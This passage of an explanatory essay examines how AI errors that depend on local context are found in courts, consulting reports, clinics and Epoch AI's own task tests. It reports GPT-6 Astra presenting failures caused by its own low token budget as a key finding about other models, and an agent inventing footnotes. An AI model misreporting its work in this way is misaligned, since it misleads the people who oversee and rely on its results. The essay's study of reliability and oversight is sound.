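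Comparisons between countries are also unreliable. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that 1,116 of the 1,600 cases in the database by June 2026 came from the United States, compared with 173 from Canada. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information there is easier to get, so these counts don't show that American lawyers are the most careless. Hicks notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who have no firm, policy or paralegal to check their work.

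The number of cases Charlotin logged fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools, which is plausible, since a model that looks cases up is less likely to invent them. But judges may also have become less inclined to write about a familiar problem, and rulings can come long after the filings. Will's sanction came almost ten months after Rollo's brief. Lawyers could also be submitting fewer invented cases but more misread ones, which are less likely to reach the database.

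Charlotin thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, because there aren't many cases "all things considered". He may well be right about invented citations, given how many documents courts receive. But his data can't show whether he is, and is even less informative about subtler errors.

Researchers can better estimate how often false citations occur by checking every document in a collection, including those nobody has complained about. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 were hallucinated. That is about 0.13% of all the references audited, and the share for 2025 must be higher because the collection also covers earlier years. This rate still covers all papers, including those written without AI.

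Brinsa describes a study in which Stanford researchers tried to estimate how much AI-assisted text reaches American courts, using 127,518 civil complaints filed in four county courts between 2020 and 2026. A good estimate would supply part of the denominator needed to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations. Someone would then have to check the citations in a random sample of the filings, which is slow but possible.

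### Invented cases and misread ones

In court filings, as in answers from legal research tools, an invented case is much easier to catch than a real one that does not support the claim. Almost anyone can look up a citation using free tools such as those from the Free Law Project. To find out whether a real case supports the claim, the checker has to read the judgment and understand the argument.

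The Mississippi orders show how much a simple lookup can miss. Aycock's court listed six invented cases in three filings. Withers's local counsel then checked every citation in his side's filings and charted the results. She found several misstatements of the law and a fake quotation in other documents, and one of the invented cases in a separate filing. The court had not mentioned any of these. Judges look up cases to decide a motion and have no reason to audit everything else in the file.

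According to Brinsa, the cases cited in Delaware were real, although Will's order also refers to fictitious citations. Rollo's side responded to the complaint as if it were enough that the cases existed. The opposing lawyers knew it was not, because they had read the cases. If they had not been willing to do so again for the corrected brief, it would probably have passed as a proper correction. It would also have been harder to fault than the original, because it no longer contained false quotations that a text search could expose.

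Opposing lawyers have reason to expose a false claim that hurts their own client, but not to point out an argument the other side has missed. If an AI-drafted brief leaves out the best defence of the client it was written for, or concedes a point that matters in another of that client's disputes, a sensible opponent keeps quiet. Hicks counts arguments that harm the client in ways that are easy to miss among AI's legal mistakes. Many of these are context errors, which only someone who knows the client's affairs and is on the client's side is likely to catch and report.

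### A report without an opponent

In July 2025 the Australian government's employment department published a report it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the rules and software used to penalise jobseekers who fail to meet the conditions of their benefits. It cited academic works that did not exist and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication.

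Christopher Rudge, a health and welfare law academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors and alerted the press in August. One reference credited a colleague of his with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. He became suspicious because he knew her work. Most readers, including the officials who had commissioned the report, would have seen nothing unusual about the title in a long bibliography.

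In October, Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. The lawyer in Mississippi had made much the same argument about her fake cases. The recommendations may be sound, but readers could not fully check the basis for them because some of the cited sources did not exist.

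A court is better placed than a client to find such errors. The other side's lawyers are paid to look for weaknesses in a brief, have the training and databases to do it, and must reply by a deadline. The judge needs the cited cases to reach a decision. Judges sometimes add a financial reward for the opponent. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports a sum of up to $10,000 in a Massachusetts insurance case.

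A client usually commissions a report because it lacks the expertise or time to do the work itself. It trusts the author and is not trying to prove the author wrong, and finding a fault after accepting the report is embarrassing for the official who accepted it. This trust need not involve automation bias, since the client may not know that a machine wrote part of the text.

The advantage of courts is smaller than the five days in Delaware suggest. In Mississippi the opponents found nothing and the court took up to five weeks, not much less than Rudge took to go to the press. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes an Oregon dispute over a family winery in which one side cited 15 invented cases and eight fabricated quotations in three briefs over five months. If anyone noticed the early ones, that did not prevent the rest. When an opponent does the checking, the opponent's client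 pays for it unless the judge orders otherwise.

Rudge could check Deloitte's references only because the department had put the report on its website. Public reports do attract critics like Rudge. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*, describes the same problem in another consulting firm's report. But much of what consultants write goes only to the client, so outside experts never see it. A client who wants the protection that a court provides would have to hire a second expert to challenge the draft before accepting it. For a A$440,000 report, a few days of a specialist's time would have been a small extra cost.

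## The newest models on one organisation's own work

Penda's clinics and Deloitte's consultants both used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and much of the other medical and legal evidence concerns models from 2024 or 2025. Newer models know more and make up less, so context errors might be temporary. A good way to test this is to give the newest models an organisation's real work and have the people who normally do it judge the results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has done this with its own work.

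### Epoch AI's tests

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to hand over three of his own tasks to AI (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026). For one task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from survey data he supplied. Ho gave it about forty comments over two rounds and still thought he would do better to start again. He thought the article suffered partly because the model knew too little about how he likes to write, which he expected to be easy to fix. For another task, a different agent copied a finished article onto a publishing site but made up the footnotes.

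His colleagues then built a larger test, in which six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new studies (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Each model got roughly the information a new employee would, along with a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no human help.

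Epoch staff marked the models' work by hand against the requirements they set for employees. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives the leading scores for October, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round with newer models in November.

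| Round | Anthropic's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% | GPT-6 Astra: 65% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |

If the tasks and the marking stayed the same, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points between reports published less than a month apart, and OpenAI's did not improve. None of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

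An average of 82% does not mean Epoch could hand over four-fifths of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the requirements a model meets may be the easier ones, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the October round if a person had submitted it. In legal research, Claude Opus 4.8 similarly earned most of the points but failed more than half the questions.

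In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one.

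In November the models still reused existing ideas in research tasks, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so asking a model to judge its own draft would be a poor safeguard.

Only some of these are context errors. Setting the token budget too low and misreading the result would be a mistake at any research group. The crowded chart is closer to a context error, because another organisation might have accepted it. The model had the relevant examples but failed to work out what they had in common, much as gpt-oss-120b ignored notes in the NHS records it was given. The gap between 82% and 100% therefore includes both context errors and ordinary weaknesses, and the averages don't show how much is due to each.

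The scores also understate how much of Epoch's work a model can do. The team removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Allowing only one attempt was also strict. Ho says colleagues usually have plenty of comments on his own drafts, so an employee's unaided first draft might not meet every requirement either.

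Epoch is an unusual place to test reliability for hospitals or law firms. A bad chart there wastes some of a designer's time, and somebody will probably notice it before publication. The test had only eleven tasks, which Epoch chose and marked according to its own taste. A hospital would care less about style and much more about a single missing fact, which might lower the score by only one point out of twenty. It could copy Epoch's method but has no reason to expect similar scores.

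### Why the two leading models scored 17 points apart

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Models with the same total can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the two models' predecessors, GPT-6 Astra (166 overall) and Fable 5.1 (164). GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167. None of Epoch's five areas of work is mathematics, while building data tools is largely programming, so Epoch would benefit more from Fable's strengths.

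That can't be the whole explanation, because those two predecessors both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks. Hong and colleagues give two other reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance on real work: benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train their models for the tests. If OpenAI's latest training had improved GPT-6.2 Astra mainly on clearly defined problems, its index score would have risen while its ability to design an experiment or a chart stayed the same. That would be consistent with the unchanged 65%, but Epoch's results don't show that it happened.

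Chance may also account for part of the gap. If the difference between the two models has a standard deviation of 25 points from one task to the next, the margin of error on the average difference across 11 tasks would be about 17 points, as large as the gap. The 25 is a guess, but that much variation is plausible for tasks as different as drawing a chart and planning a study.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on 206 tasks from fields that include chip design, finance, law and biology. Kan and colleagues nevertheless considered it bad at software engineering. An organisation choosing between the two models would learn little from the index, and might be misled by another organisation's test.

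### Instructions with the context removed

Epoch gave every model the same background information, so its test can't show how much worse the models would do with less. OpenAI tested an older model with less information. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by a model and a professional. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 matched the professionals by February 2026.

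GDPval's normal instructions are unusually complete, specifying where to look in the attached files, how to approach the problem and what the finished document should look like. For one experiment, the OpenAI team removed much of this detail, cutting the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length. GPT-5 then had to work out what to produce and where to find the information it needed.

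GPT-5 did worse on the shorter instructions, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that it struggled in particular to figure out the context. They show the drop in a chart but give no figure for it in the text. They also used an earlier version of the task set, so the drop can't be compared directly with the main results. There appears to be no published repeat of the test with a later model, so GPT-5.2's parity with professionals has been shown only on fully explained tasks.

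The experiment was fairly easy in one respect, because the data was still in the attached files and a better model could have found it. Searching would not reveal a particular manager's formatting preferences, though. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to GPT-5, because the human work came from professionals who knew the task in full. A person who had only the short version might have struggled too. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge or on talking to colleagues, where a newcomer would be at the greatest disadvantage.

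Even a modest loss of quality can make a model not worth using. A GDPval task took a professional 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's version took 109. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task unaided

GPT-5 took four to five minutes per task and beat the professional's work 39% of the time. With the model, the expected time per task is about 360 minutes, so the professional works 1.12 times as fast as without it. If the success rate were 80%, the expected time would fall to about 195 minutes. Below a success rate of about 28%, reviewing the model's work takes more time than the model saves. If an organisation's staff don't write down the context, its success rate could fall below 28% with a model that saves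 another organisation hours.

The OpenAI team acknowledges that the formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts graded the work that had been judged worse than a professional's, and they rated about 3% of GPT-5's share catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. That is less than 2% of all GPT-5's work, a rate that a research group might tolerate but a hospital could not.

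### The same duty at different stakes

The rules of a profession are also part of the context. Doctors and lawyers both have a duty of honesty, but the duty differs. British medical guidance allows a doctor to withhold information in the rare case where disclosure itself would seriously harm the patient. Above all, a lawyer must not mislead the court, even when the truth hurts the client.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, tested whether 12 models follow professional rules on honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. They took the rules from 24 professional and regulatory documents in medicine, law, finance and national security, then wrote 107 scenarios. Each model answered every scenario ten times. On average, 95.9% of the actions the models recommended matched the professional rule.

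The models were less consistent in how they justified these actions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cited the right professional framework in 76.9% of its answers, but Gemma 2 27B did so in 25.6%. Many of the other answers cited a general principle instead. A model may therefore choose the right action without applying the rule that makes it right, and it could go wrong when the rule and the principle call for different actions.

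In a second experiment, the researchers changed details of a scenario that should not have affected the answer. They named the profession or left the model to infer it, asked the model to decide or only to advise, and made the consequences more or less serious. Some professional rules change once the danger is serious enough, so the researchers kept the more and less serious versions on the same side of any such threshold.

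| What changed | Appropriate actions |
|---|---|
| Profession named / left to infer | 89.1% / 88.1% |
| Model decides / advises | 89.0% / 88.1% |
| High stakes / low stakes | 93.7% / 83.4% |

The first two changes had little effect. Changing the stakes made a difference of 10.3 points on average, but far more in some cases. Llama 3.1 70B acted appropriately every time when a patient was owed information with serious consequences, but only 8.8% of the time when the consequences were minor, although the duty to tell the patient was the same.

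The effect reversed for medical confidentiality, where ten of the 12 models did worse when more was at stake. Gemma 3 27B protected the patient's privacy in 92.5% of the low-stakes answers and 30% of the high-stakes ones. The likely cause of both results is that the models disclosed more readily as the situation looked more serious, which helps when they have a duty to disclose but does harm when they should keep information confidential.

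A hospital that tested such a model only on dramatic cases would conclude that it is honest without learning how it handles small mistakes, which are far more common. In the medication tests by Hou and colleagues, models often kept a warning after a new fact had made it unnecessary. Here, models changed their answer because of a fact that should not have affected it. More context in the prompt gives a model more chances to make either kind of error.

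Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi expected newer and larger models to do better but found no clear pattern. This is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, because most of the 12 were small or mid-sized and several, such as Llama 3.1 70B, dated from 2024. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the rules or the scenarios. Three of the tested models also served as the judges, and the choice of judge sometimes changed the results a great deal. On keeping national security secrets, the gap between high and low stakes was 78 points when scored by the panel but almost zero when scored by GPT-5.6 Luna alone. The overall gap of about ten points is more reliable, since it was between 9 and 11 with each judge alone.

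### Which context errors better models remove

General progress probably reduces context errors when the model can look up the relevant facts. Much of Epoch's work depends on its house style and research standards, and Fable 5.2 met considerably more of the requirements than Fable 5.1. Future models should also get better at navigating a large set of files when given short instructions, although the GDPval experiment shows only that GPT-5 had difficulty with this.

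The errors that remain may be harder to see. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the gaps in Fable 5.2 are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. An example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests AI agents on American tax work, fits this description. A client called Anna had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that she could claim a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit either way.

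Every statement in the answer was true, but it left out a deadline. The owner must have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale, so Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, and a long delay could cost her a great deal. An adviser who knew how often sales fall through would have warned her. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding such gaps because it sells training data, but anyone can verify this one by checking the dates.

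However capable a model is, it can't supply a fact that only a colleague knows. It could notice that the fact is missing and ask for it, which may be the most valuable ability better models can offer an organisation. None of the three tests gave much credit for asking. Epoch allowed no human help, GDPval expected a finished product in one go, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave half marks to a qualified answer that straddled the rule. The newest models might be much better at asking than these scores suggest.

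Progress could also change which errors dominate. At the hypothetical walk-in clinic, 1.9% of answers contained a medical mistake and another 3.2% were medically sound but broke a local rule. Suppose a new model makes three-quarters fewer medical mistakes but knows no more about the clinic. The total failure rate falls from 5.1% to about 3.7%, and context errors rise from 63% to 87% of failures. A reviewer checking only for medical mistakes would see a much better tool, but the clinic's staff would still have to correct about one answer in thirty for breaking a local rule.

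## How errors specific to a context are found

A reader who does not know a clinic's rule cannot tell an answer that breaks it from one that follows it. To find a context error, someone has to supply the fact that the model lacked or ignored. Methods differ in where that fact comes from and whether it is available before anyone acts on the answer.

### The model's own doubt and a second model

The easiest check is to look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output. Software can request a confidence rating, or put the same question to the model several times and flag the cases where the answers differ. This can catch mistakes that vary between runs, and the NHS reviews often varied in this way. It is much less useful for the insulin error, because every run starts from a record that doesn't mention a pump.

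A confidence rating has the same weakness. It can be high, correctly, for the claim that people with type 1 diabetes need insulin, when the doubt should be about whether the prescription list is complete. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a test by Succi and colleagues in which models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping several possibilities open. A model that settles early on one explanation gives little warning that there might be another.

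A second model can check the first one's answer against the material both have. In simulated consultations described in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, an AI agent invented 728 patient statements and test measurements, and a filter built on Llama 4 blocked 532 of them (73%). Such inventions suit a filter well because they conflict with what the patient said or the tests showed. The 196 that got through affected the diagnosis in 149 cases.

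The second model does worse when the mistake is in the material itself. Medical Economics (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a false detail in each case and gave the cases to six models. GPT-4o did best, but it still elaborated on the false detail 53% of the time. That fell to 23% when the prompt warned that the input might contain inaccuracies. Such a warning directs the model to check the details in the input, so it would probably help less when a fact is missing.

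Agreement between models can be very misleading when they lack the same facts. Suppose three models each err in 5% of cases. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in about one in 8,000 cases, and a hospital could reasonably trust a unanimous answer. If half of each model's errors instead came from the same missing facts, all three would be wrong together in at least 2.5% of cases, or one in 40. They may even give the same wrong answer, because it is the sensible conclusion from an incomplete record.

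Zhao similarly argues that, in grading, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. Kellogg and colleagues say that models used as judges need validation and oversight of their own. The second model would need different information to catch the insulin error, such as the hospital's letters. The first model might not have made the error if it had been given those letters.

### What a reviewer catches

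Most organisations rely on a professional to read a model's answer before anyone acts on it. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend this for medical AI. It calls the policy's premise fragile because clinicians who are already short of time must reliably spot errors made by complex systems.

The benefit of review depends on what the reviewer knows. Suppose a model errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. The share that gets through is:

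5% × 20% = 1%

Now suppose that half the errors turn on context the reviewer doesn't have, and that the reviewer catches none of those:

(2.5% × 20%) + (2.5% × 100%) = 3%

Asking this reviewer to be more careful would achieve little, because 2.5% of cases would still be wrong even if the reviewer caught every error they had the facts to detect. Giving the reviewer the missing facts would bring the rate back down to 1%, even with no improvement in attention. For example, an excellent pharmacist who checks prescriptions for twenty clinics from a central office may not know that one of them has run out of a drug.

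The 80% catch rate is also optimistic. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study of simulated encounters in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. About 13% of the clinicians found none, and detection did not improve when the stakes were higher. With a catch rate of 15.8%, 4.2% of cases in the first calculation would go wrong instead of 1%.

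Experienced doctors can also miss errors in AI drafts. Medical Economics reports on a study in which 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts of replies to patients. One draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency. Five of the 20 flagged the omission. Spotting it took ordinary medical knowledge, so a lack of local knowledge can't explain why the other 15 didn't flag it.

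### Randomised trials of automation bias

Reviewers may miss errors because of tiredness, lack of knowledge or automation bias. A randomised trial can test for automation bias by controlling which doctors see bad advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran such a trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

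Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the suggestions unaltered, and for the other half the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of those three cases. A woman had drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable cause of muscle weakness. The altered suggestion was ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it cited a muscle test that the doctors had not been given.

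| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with a planted error. Participants could choose whether to use the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group used it.

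The trial probably overstates automation bias in one respect. The comparison group had good advice and no group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from bad suggestions with the loss of help from good ones. An earlier American study led by Sarah Jabbour, which Bihorac also describes, compared doctors with their own unaided work. It used a predictive model for patients with acute respiratory failure, not a language model. When the predictions were systematically biased, the accuracy of the 457 clinicians fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level, so bad advice can itself do harm. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

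Every participant in the Pakistani trial had taken the course in AI, so the trial can't support Ashoo's conclusion that the training made no difference.

A second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy. Seventy-two doctors trained in AI evaluated six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmarks, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each suggestion. The rating was the average of assessments by three models from different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

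This is good evidence that a second opinion from other models can make doctors examine a bad answer more closely. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the ratings together, so we can't tell which of them helped. In both trials the patients existed only as written cases, so there were no other facts about them to find. In a real clinic, three models reading the diabetic woman's record might well give the urgent insulin a green light, and her doctor would then have another reason not to phone the hospital.

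Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Better models will gain that credibility in ordinary use, since a reviewer may see hundreds of good answers before the first bad one.

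Context errors are probably among the errors that reviewers are most likely to accept. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. A doctor can look up a dose in a minute, but checking whether another hospital supplies a patient's insulin may mean phoning a department that has closed for the day.

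### When a doctor's error feeds the model's

The first calculation above multiplies two error rates because an error gets through only if both the model and the reviewer fail. A 2026 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* argues that the reasoning errors of clinicians and chatbots do not cancel out in this way. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) summarises the paper as arguing that these errors stack.

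Errors can arise when the doctor's opinion becomes part of the question. Bihorac describes a randomised trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft, in which 70 American physicians worked through written cases with an AI model. The model's answer included all three of a physician's suggested diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had been given them beforehand, but in only 3% when it answered first. A doctor who mentions a suspicion and then finds it in the reply may take this as confirmation, when the model has mostly repeated it. Similarly, the model used in Kenya sometimes endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes.

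The overlap figures come from an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges. Repeating a correct diagnosis also does no harm. Overall reasoning scores were 85% when the model went first and 82% when the physician did, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial shows that a model's agreement is not independent evidence, but it does not show that the order changes how well doctors reason.

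W. Michael Brode, whose review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* is probably the paper Seugling summarises, recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before consulting AI and that developers build this step into the software. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In another experiment Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI system became less and less reliable, and writing down their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. Bihorac suggests that a hospital buying a diagnostic tool ask for a demonstration in which the doctor and the model each record an opinion before seeing the other's. That would keep the two opinions separate, but both could still miss the same information if they were based on the same incomplete record.

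A more radical view is that human reviewers should be removed. In an August 2026 *JAMA* essay quoted by Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors, including the technology investor Vinod Khosla, argue that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, having people correct it is likely to make the results worse. The Stanford trial of GPT-5.4 gives this some support, since doctors with access to the model did worse than the leading models working alone. But the doctors and models in that trial had only the written case, so it is weak evidence about a doctor who has treated the patient for ten years and knows something the model doesn't.

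### Local validation and silent trials

An organisation can also look for errors before the model's answers affect anyone. The best-known argument for local testing is based on an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that Epic sold with its record software. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the alarm on 38,455 stays at their own hospital.

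Epic had reported that the alarm scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time. At Michigan it did so only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

Unlike predictive models such as this alarm, a general-purpose model won't necessarily get worse on a new hospital's patients, but Kellogg and colleagues still expect it to behave differently across populations in ways that are hard to predict. If they are right, a hospital has just as much reason to run its own test, even if it has less idea what it will find.

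To validate a general model locally, an organisation would collect a representative sample of its own cases and decide in advance what counts as a failure. The people marking the answers should know how the organisation works, since outsiders would pass the ramipril and insulin advice that the NHS clinician rejected. Validation also needs repeating, because a vendor may update a model without a hospital knowing. Zhao cites research that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT tested only months apart. Changes to the prompt, the retrieval software or the filters can also make an old result obsolete. An organisation could keep a fixed set of difficult local cases and rerun them after every change, as Stanford does for its automations.

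In a silent trial, the model answers current cases while staff work as usual without seeing its answers. Afterwards, someone compares the model's advice with what the staff did and investigates the differences. The big advantage over old records, which were a poor guide in the NHS study, is that investigators can still ask the people who handled the case. For example, a nurse who saw the diabetic woman that morning can say that she wears a pump.

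Silent trials miss cases in which the model and the staff make the same mistake, because there is no difference to investigate. They also can't measure automation bias, since staff can't defer to advice they haven't seen. They raise an ethical problem too, because urgent warnings may go unread. While Penda's software was running silently, it produced several red alerts about a patient with chest pain who later died. A hospital should decide before a silent trial whether someone will read urgent output in time to intervene, even if this means the trial is no longer fully silent.

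### Sample audits

Once a system is in use, an organisation can draw a random sample of its answers and have experts check them. A clean sample is weaker evidence than it looks, though. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, which is approximately:

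highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

A model that makes no errors in 100 cases could still have a failure rate of 3%. An organisation that wants to rule out a rate above 0.5% needs about 600 cases without an error.

The rule assumes that the auditors recognise every failure they see. If they lack the context for half the errors and catch 80% of the rest, as in the second calculation above, they recognise only 40%. An audit of 100 cases that finds no failures is then consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 7.4%. Something like this may have happened at Penda, whose own audit of 100 cases found nothing unsafe before an outside panel found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of visits. Zhao notes that checking more cases reduces the uncertainty from sampling but does not correct a biased judge.

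Context errors also tend to cluster in small groups. Suppose one patient in twenty gets a medicine from a hospital that the GP's list doesn't show. A random sample of 100 will include about five such patients, and even if all five answers are fine, the model could still be wrong for nearly half of that group. Checking 100 of these patients and weighting the result by their share of the practice would be better, but the practice has to suspect the problem first. Zhao describes this kind of reweighting as a legitimate way to learn about reliability from difficult cases.

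Audit results also depend on the task and on what the auditors look for. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a review by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* applied Asgari's categories at a Japanese hospital and reports 19 hallucinations but only one omission. The documents were different, and the Japanese summaries may have been more complete. The auditors may also have missed some omissions, because finding them requires reading the whole record and not just the summary. Neither audit would detect a missing fact that was never entered in the record.

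An organisation also can't audit uses it doesn't know about. Kellogg and colleagues warn that staff may develop their own prompts for private use and never report them. They recommend giving staff recognition and resources for disclosing these prompts. That seems more promising than a ban, which would give staff another reason to hide them.

### Complaints and outcomes

The remaining way to find an error is to wait for its consequences. The person who complains often knows the fact the model lacked. The diabetic woman knows where her insulin comes from and would probably object at once if her GP prescribed more. In court, opposing lawyers can object in the same way when the mistake hurts their client.

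Many people affected by an error can't recognise it. The frail 80-year-old woman in the NHS study had come off four heart drugs. If a doctor had restarted them, she might well have taken them, and a fall two months later could have seemed a normal part of old age. Professionals don't reliably complain either, as the small number of ratings in Brussels showed, so a hospital can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence of a low error rate.

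Outcome figures don't depend on anyone noticing an error, but they require an enormous number of cases, as Penda's trial showed. They can reveal a large and rapid harm, but are close to useless for detecting advice that breaks a local rule and sends someone on a wasted journey.

Complaints do suggest an easier check. If the patient or client has the missing fact, staff can ask for it before acting. One question to the diabetic woman would have been enough, while having more models read her record would not have helped.

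The table below lists errors, some of them factual, from each of the cases above. Most of the context errors were found because someone already knew how the place or the profession worked.

| Case | Error | Who found it | When | With what knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS medication reviews | Advice to start insulin that a hospital was probably supplying | A clinician with expertise in medicines | During the research, before anyone could act on it | How hospitals supply insulin |
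| Specialist clinical tools | Omitted urgent tests and referrals | Panels of physicians, whose ratings a model applied | In a benchmark, with no patient at risk | General and specialist medicine, but no hospital's local rules |
| Penda's clinics | "FGC" read as female genital circumcision | A panel of Kenyan physicians | After the visits | The officers' shorthand |
| Hospital record assistants | Plausible but wrong dose totals at Duke | Clinicians testing a prompt | Before any total entered a patient's record | How doctors write doses in notes |
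| Legal research tools | An answer on gun law that was wrong in the Fifth Circuit | Academic researchers | In a test, before any client relied on it | Which court's ruling applied |
| Delaware court brief | Real cases cited for principles they did not contain | Opposing lawyers | Within five days of filing | The text of the cited cases |
| Mississippi court briefs | Six invented cases | The court | Up to five weeks after filing | A search for the cases |
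| Deloitte's report | An invented book credited to a real academic | A colleague of that academic | After publication | Her field and her work |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Runs cut short by a low token budget, presented as a finding | Epoch's staff | When they marked the work | How such experiments should run |

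## Does the model or the institution decide reliability?

People who knew how a clinic, a court or a profession worked found most of the context errors described above. This supports the view that reliability comes from the institution around a model. But better models make fewer errors for an institution to catch. The cases allow a rough test of both views.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

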